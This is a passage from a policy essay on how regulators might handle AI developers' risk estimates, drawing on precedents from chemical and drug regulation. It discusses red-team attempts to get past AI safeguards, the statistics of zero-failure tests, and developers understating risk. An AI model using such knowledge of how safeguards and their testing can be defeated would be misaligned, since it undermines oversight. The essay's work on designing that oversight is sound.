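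Clean test results on single steps can also mislead a regulator about the risk from repeated attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, each of which an AI agent has failed ten times out of ten, and asks how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress. A developer that reports only the clean record therefore omits the more important fact, which is what happens after a failure.

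Testers can also estimate how many kinds of failure they have missed, at least in ordinary use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the chance of a type of failure that has not yet appeared. If testers have seen many types exactly once, that suggests there are others they haven't seen. In the paper's simulations, the test sessions came from the same population as the sessions they were meant to predict, whereas attackers looking for a weakness would not behave like a random sample of users.

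*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes these limits in safety-critical software. Faster computers allow far more simulated testing than in 1990, but engineers then have to worry about whether the simulation is right. Following good practice doesn't prove a low failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini still want engineers to state probabilities, because a careful calculation can show that there is little reason for confidence. Strigini (2025) adds that writing out the argument can expose an outlandish claim and lead to a more modest, supportable one.

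A developer's estimate should carry a good deal of weight for frequent, measurable failures, but very little as evidence that a catastrophe is rare. A regulator still has to decide how to use the estimate.

### Minimum protections and one-way estimates

Regulators could require certain protections whatever the developer's estimate, as the output floor does for bank capital. Congress took this approach in 1958 when it banned food additives found to cause cancer, even if a company calculated that the risk was tiny.

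The ban also covered cancer-causing drugs for farm animals. According to *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1983 report known as the "Red Book", Congress relaxed the rule in 1962 for drugs that left no residue in meat. Chemists then developed more sensitive tests and discovered that some residue always remains. From 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed ignoring residues that its approved tests could not detect, if those tests could find any amount posing a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The FDA therefore needed a risk estimate to apply a rule that was designed to work without one.

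For AI, minimum protections might include security against theft and a second safeguard in case the first fails. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds that companies could make stricter but not weaker, and a shared way to measure whether a model has crossed them. The main drawback is that developers of harmless models would have to pay for protections they don't need.

Under a one-way rule, an estimate can add to a developer's duties but can't reduce them. Similarly, the largest American banks must already use the stricter of two capital calculations. The idea suits AI because an estimate based on known routes to disaster can show that a model is over a risk limit, but not that it is under one. A one-way rule removes the reward for an unusually low estimate, but developers would still be tempted to hide a high one because it would bring extra duties.

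### Assumptions that the regulator chooses

A regulator can also choose the disputed assumptions itself and let the developer do the calculation. US agencies began doing this for cancer risk in the 1970s. The Red Book calls such choices "inference guidelines". A default is an assumption that applies unless there is good evidence against it. For example, assessors might count benign tumours as evidence of cancer by default, so that they don't have to argue about it for every chemical.

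OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adopted the strictest version in 1980. A company that wanted OSHA to disregard benign tumours needed at least two good lifetime studies in each of two mammal species, and had to let the agency examine the tissue slides. OSHA had completed only seven rules in nine years and hoped the guidelines would save time. But the guidelines took three years, produced a record of more than 250,000 pages, and had still not been used when the Red Book came out. After the Supreme Court's benzene ruling, OSHA had to revise them, and new leaders then reconsidered the whole policy.

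The Red Book favoured more flexible defaults, which scientists would review periodically and could set aside given convincing evidence. A 1994 National Academies review similarly describes the EPA's defaults as guidelines that the agency may depart from. EPA (2005) also allows defaults where scientific information is unavailable.

Industry objected that cautious defaults disguise policy as science. The Red Book replied that every risk assessment contains policy choices, and that written defaults make them easier to see. That is a good answer, and it applies to AI. A developer that assumes safeguards block 90% of attackers is also making a policy choice, but it has no public mandate to do so.

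A regulator can also change its defaults in industry's favour. ProPublica reports that for almost 40 years, EPA scientists had to assume that chemicals which cause cancer by damaging DNA are dangerous even in small amounts. In December 2025 the agency instead proposed a threshold of 0.3 parts per million for formaldehyde. AIHA's *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025) reports that, as a result, the agency no longer expected some workplace uses to present an unreasonable risk.

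EPA (2025) says that it followed its scientific advisers and that preventing irritation would also protect people from cancer. UCSF PRHE's *EPA’s proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) points out that the EPA's draft closely follows arguments an industry panel made in May 2024. The similarity doesn't prove that the EPA is wrong. But an AI developer that can't choose its own assumptions would have good reason to lobby whoever chooses them.

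### Upper estimates and the burden of proof

A regulator can use the top of the plausible range of risk rather than the developer's best guess. The main advantage of this method is that it rewards developers for measuring risk well. A developer with little evidence has a wide range and therefore a high upper estimate, which more testing can lower.

But multiplying several cautious estimates can make the result far more cautious than intended. The method for cyberattacks described earlier multiplies four quantities. Suppose they are independent and the analyst uses a 95% upper limit for each. If the uncertainty about each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the truth will exceed the final result about once in 2,000 cases, rather than once in 20. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this effect, and the EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments* records a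 similar complaint from commenters on its cancer guidelines. Analysts can avoid the problem by calculating the range for the final result and taking the upper limit only once.

Upper limits can also distort comparisons. If a new filter stops 100 out of 100 independent attacks, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3%. An old filter that failed 200 times in 10,000 has an upper limit of about 2.2%. A regulator comparing the two limits would keep the old filter, though the new one may be much better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) therefore recommends basing decisions on all the available information and the full range of uncertainty.

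The burden of proof matters more than the choice of estimate. In the United States, a company must show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Laws from the 1950s and early 1960s also required sellers of food additives, animal drugs and pesticides to demonstrate safety first. REACH, the EU's chemicals law, follows the principle "no data, no market", which gives companies a reason to finish their studies. Putting the burden of proof on companies causes delays that harm society, and small companies may struggle with the expense.

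Such a rule can fail if it demands proof that nobody can provide, because regulators then either ban everything or accept something weaker without admitting it. Littlewood and Strigini accuse aviation regulators of accepting something weaker. Some aircraft equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could demonstrate this for software, so officials certified it based on how engineers had developed it. Littlewood and Strigini would rather regulators set a less strict requirement at first and openly treat it as a decision about acceptable risk. Regulators could likewise require an AI developer to prove things that testers can measure, such as how often skilled attackers get past its safeguards, instead of requiring proof that a pandemic is nearly impossible.

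### Publication, scoring and penalties

Publishing the assumptions takes little work and lets outsiders redo the calculation. Developers are far from doing this. Kaur looked at nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave both the number of harmful answers and the number of trials. Her proposed template would also require developers to report how they counted trials and what their testers can detect, and she wants them to register their criteria before seeing the results.

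Even a government can stop publishing risk estimates when doing so becomes inconvenient. For decades, American communities used the EPA's estimates of cancer risk from air pollution to hold companies to account. Mulkey (2026) reports in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that the agency left them out of its 2026 release. A duty to publish is safer if it is set by statute and outsiders can sue when the data don't appear.

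A regulator could also ask developers to predict smaller incidents, such as filter failures or bypassed safeguards, and score the predictions. A developer that expects five incidents in a quarter has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having 20 or more if its forecast is right and the incidents are independent. If it did have 20, officials would have a reason to distrust its other estimates. But a developer that counts its own incidents can improve its score by overlooking some, so outsiders need to look for them too.

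Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for rare events. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. If the true chance is 30%, an honest forecast has an average penalty of 0.21 and a forecast of 10% has a penalty of 0.25. If the true chance is 1%, the honest penalty is 0.0099 and a forecast of 0.1% has a penalty of 0.00998, so a developer that understated the risk tenfold would barely worsen its score. A good record on small incidents is some evidence of honesty and competence, but a developer can have one and still be wrong about catastrophes.

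Fines have to be large to deter misstatement. Suppose an understated estimate lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $500 million, and the state has a one in ten chance of detecting the understatement. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion to make this unprofitable on average. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Heavy fines for estimates that turn out wrong would encourage developers to write vaguely, so legislators should instead impose them for concealing tests and inventing data. These violations are easier to prove if developers must keep dated drafts and raw results.

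### Which safeguards change the decision

In the invented attack example, the limit is 100 extra deaths a year. The developer estimates 20, compared with 200 without safeguards, because it believes its safeguards block 90% of the model's added help. Suppose its only evidence is that four independent teams, as skilled as real attackers, each tried and failed to get past the safeguards. If each team had a 53% chance of success, all four would still fail about 5% of the time, so the upper estimate is about 105 deaths, which is above the limit.

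| Rule | Extra deaths a year that count | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the developer's estimate | 20 | Release |
| Use the upper estimate, four teams | 105 | Wait |
| Use the upper estimate, five teams | 90 | Release |
| Assume that safeguards block 40% until tests show more | 120 | Wait |
| Developer must prove safety, experts say 20 to 200 | 200 | Wait |
| Regulator must prove danger, experts say 20 to 200 | 20 | Release |
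| Publish, score or fine, but use the developer's estimate | 20 | Release |

Publication, scoring and fines don't affect this release unless they lead the developer to submit a different number. They mostly improve later estimates, which is useful but too late if the first mistake is a catastrophe. Using the upper estimate, using the regulator's assumption, or putting the burden of proof on the developer would each stop the release. Under the upper estimate, however, a fifth failed attempt would be enough to allow it. Five teams' failures are limited evidence, so a regulator might want a stricter confidence level for deaths on this scale.

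A minimum protection can keep the model under the limit even when the developer's estimate is badly wrong. Suppose the law requires a second safeguard that stops half of the attackers who get past the first. If the first blocks only 30% of attackers, the model would add 140 deaths with that safeguard alone and 70 with both, provided that the same trick doesn't defeat both. A one-way rule would keep the second safeguard in place even if the developer argued that 20 deaths without it is low enough.

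### The price of caution

Waiting for more tests can lead to deaths, as in the earlier example of a model that helps doctors with diagnoses. A regulator could prevent many of these deaths by letting hospitals use the model during the tests, since few attackers would have access to it there.

Fixed minimums can become outdated, as the rule on drug residues did. An expiry date forces a review, but if the protection disappears on that date, developers gain by stalling. It would be better for only the particular test or figure to expire. The duty to have a working protection would continue, and the old figure would apply until officials agree on a new one.

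If a high risk estimate can tighten oversight but a low one can never relax it, developers have less reason to pay for good tests, and regulators may end up with worse information. Legislators could make the tests compulsory, but developers could still do them badly. A better solution is to let regulators relax oversight when an independent body has repeated the tests and agrees with the result.

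OSHA's cancer policy had a procedure of this kind. The directors of three federal research institutes would review the guidelines every three years, and anyone could petition for a change. OSHA could amend the guidelines only through a separate public process, so a company could not get them rewritten in the middle of its own case. An industry group called the procedure "time-consuming and ponderous". Three years between reviews would be too long for AI. A yearly review with a fixed deadline would make more sense.

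The formaldehyde dispute suggests a further condition, that officials who relax an assumption should publish results under both the old and new assumptions for several years. If a model's estimated risk fell from 120 deaths to 20 because of the change, readers could then see that the model had not become any safer.
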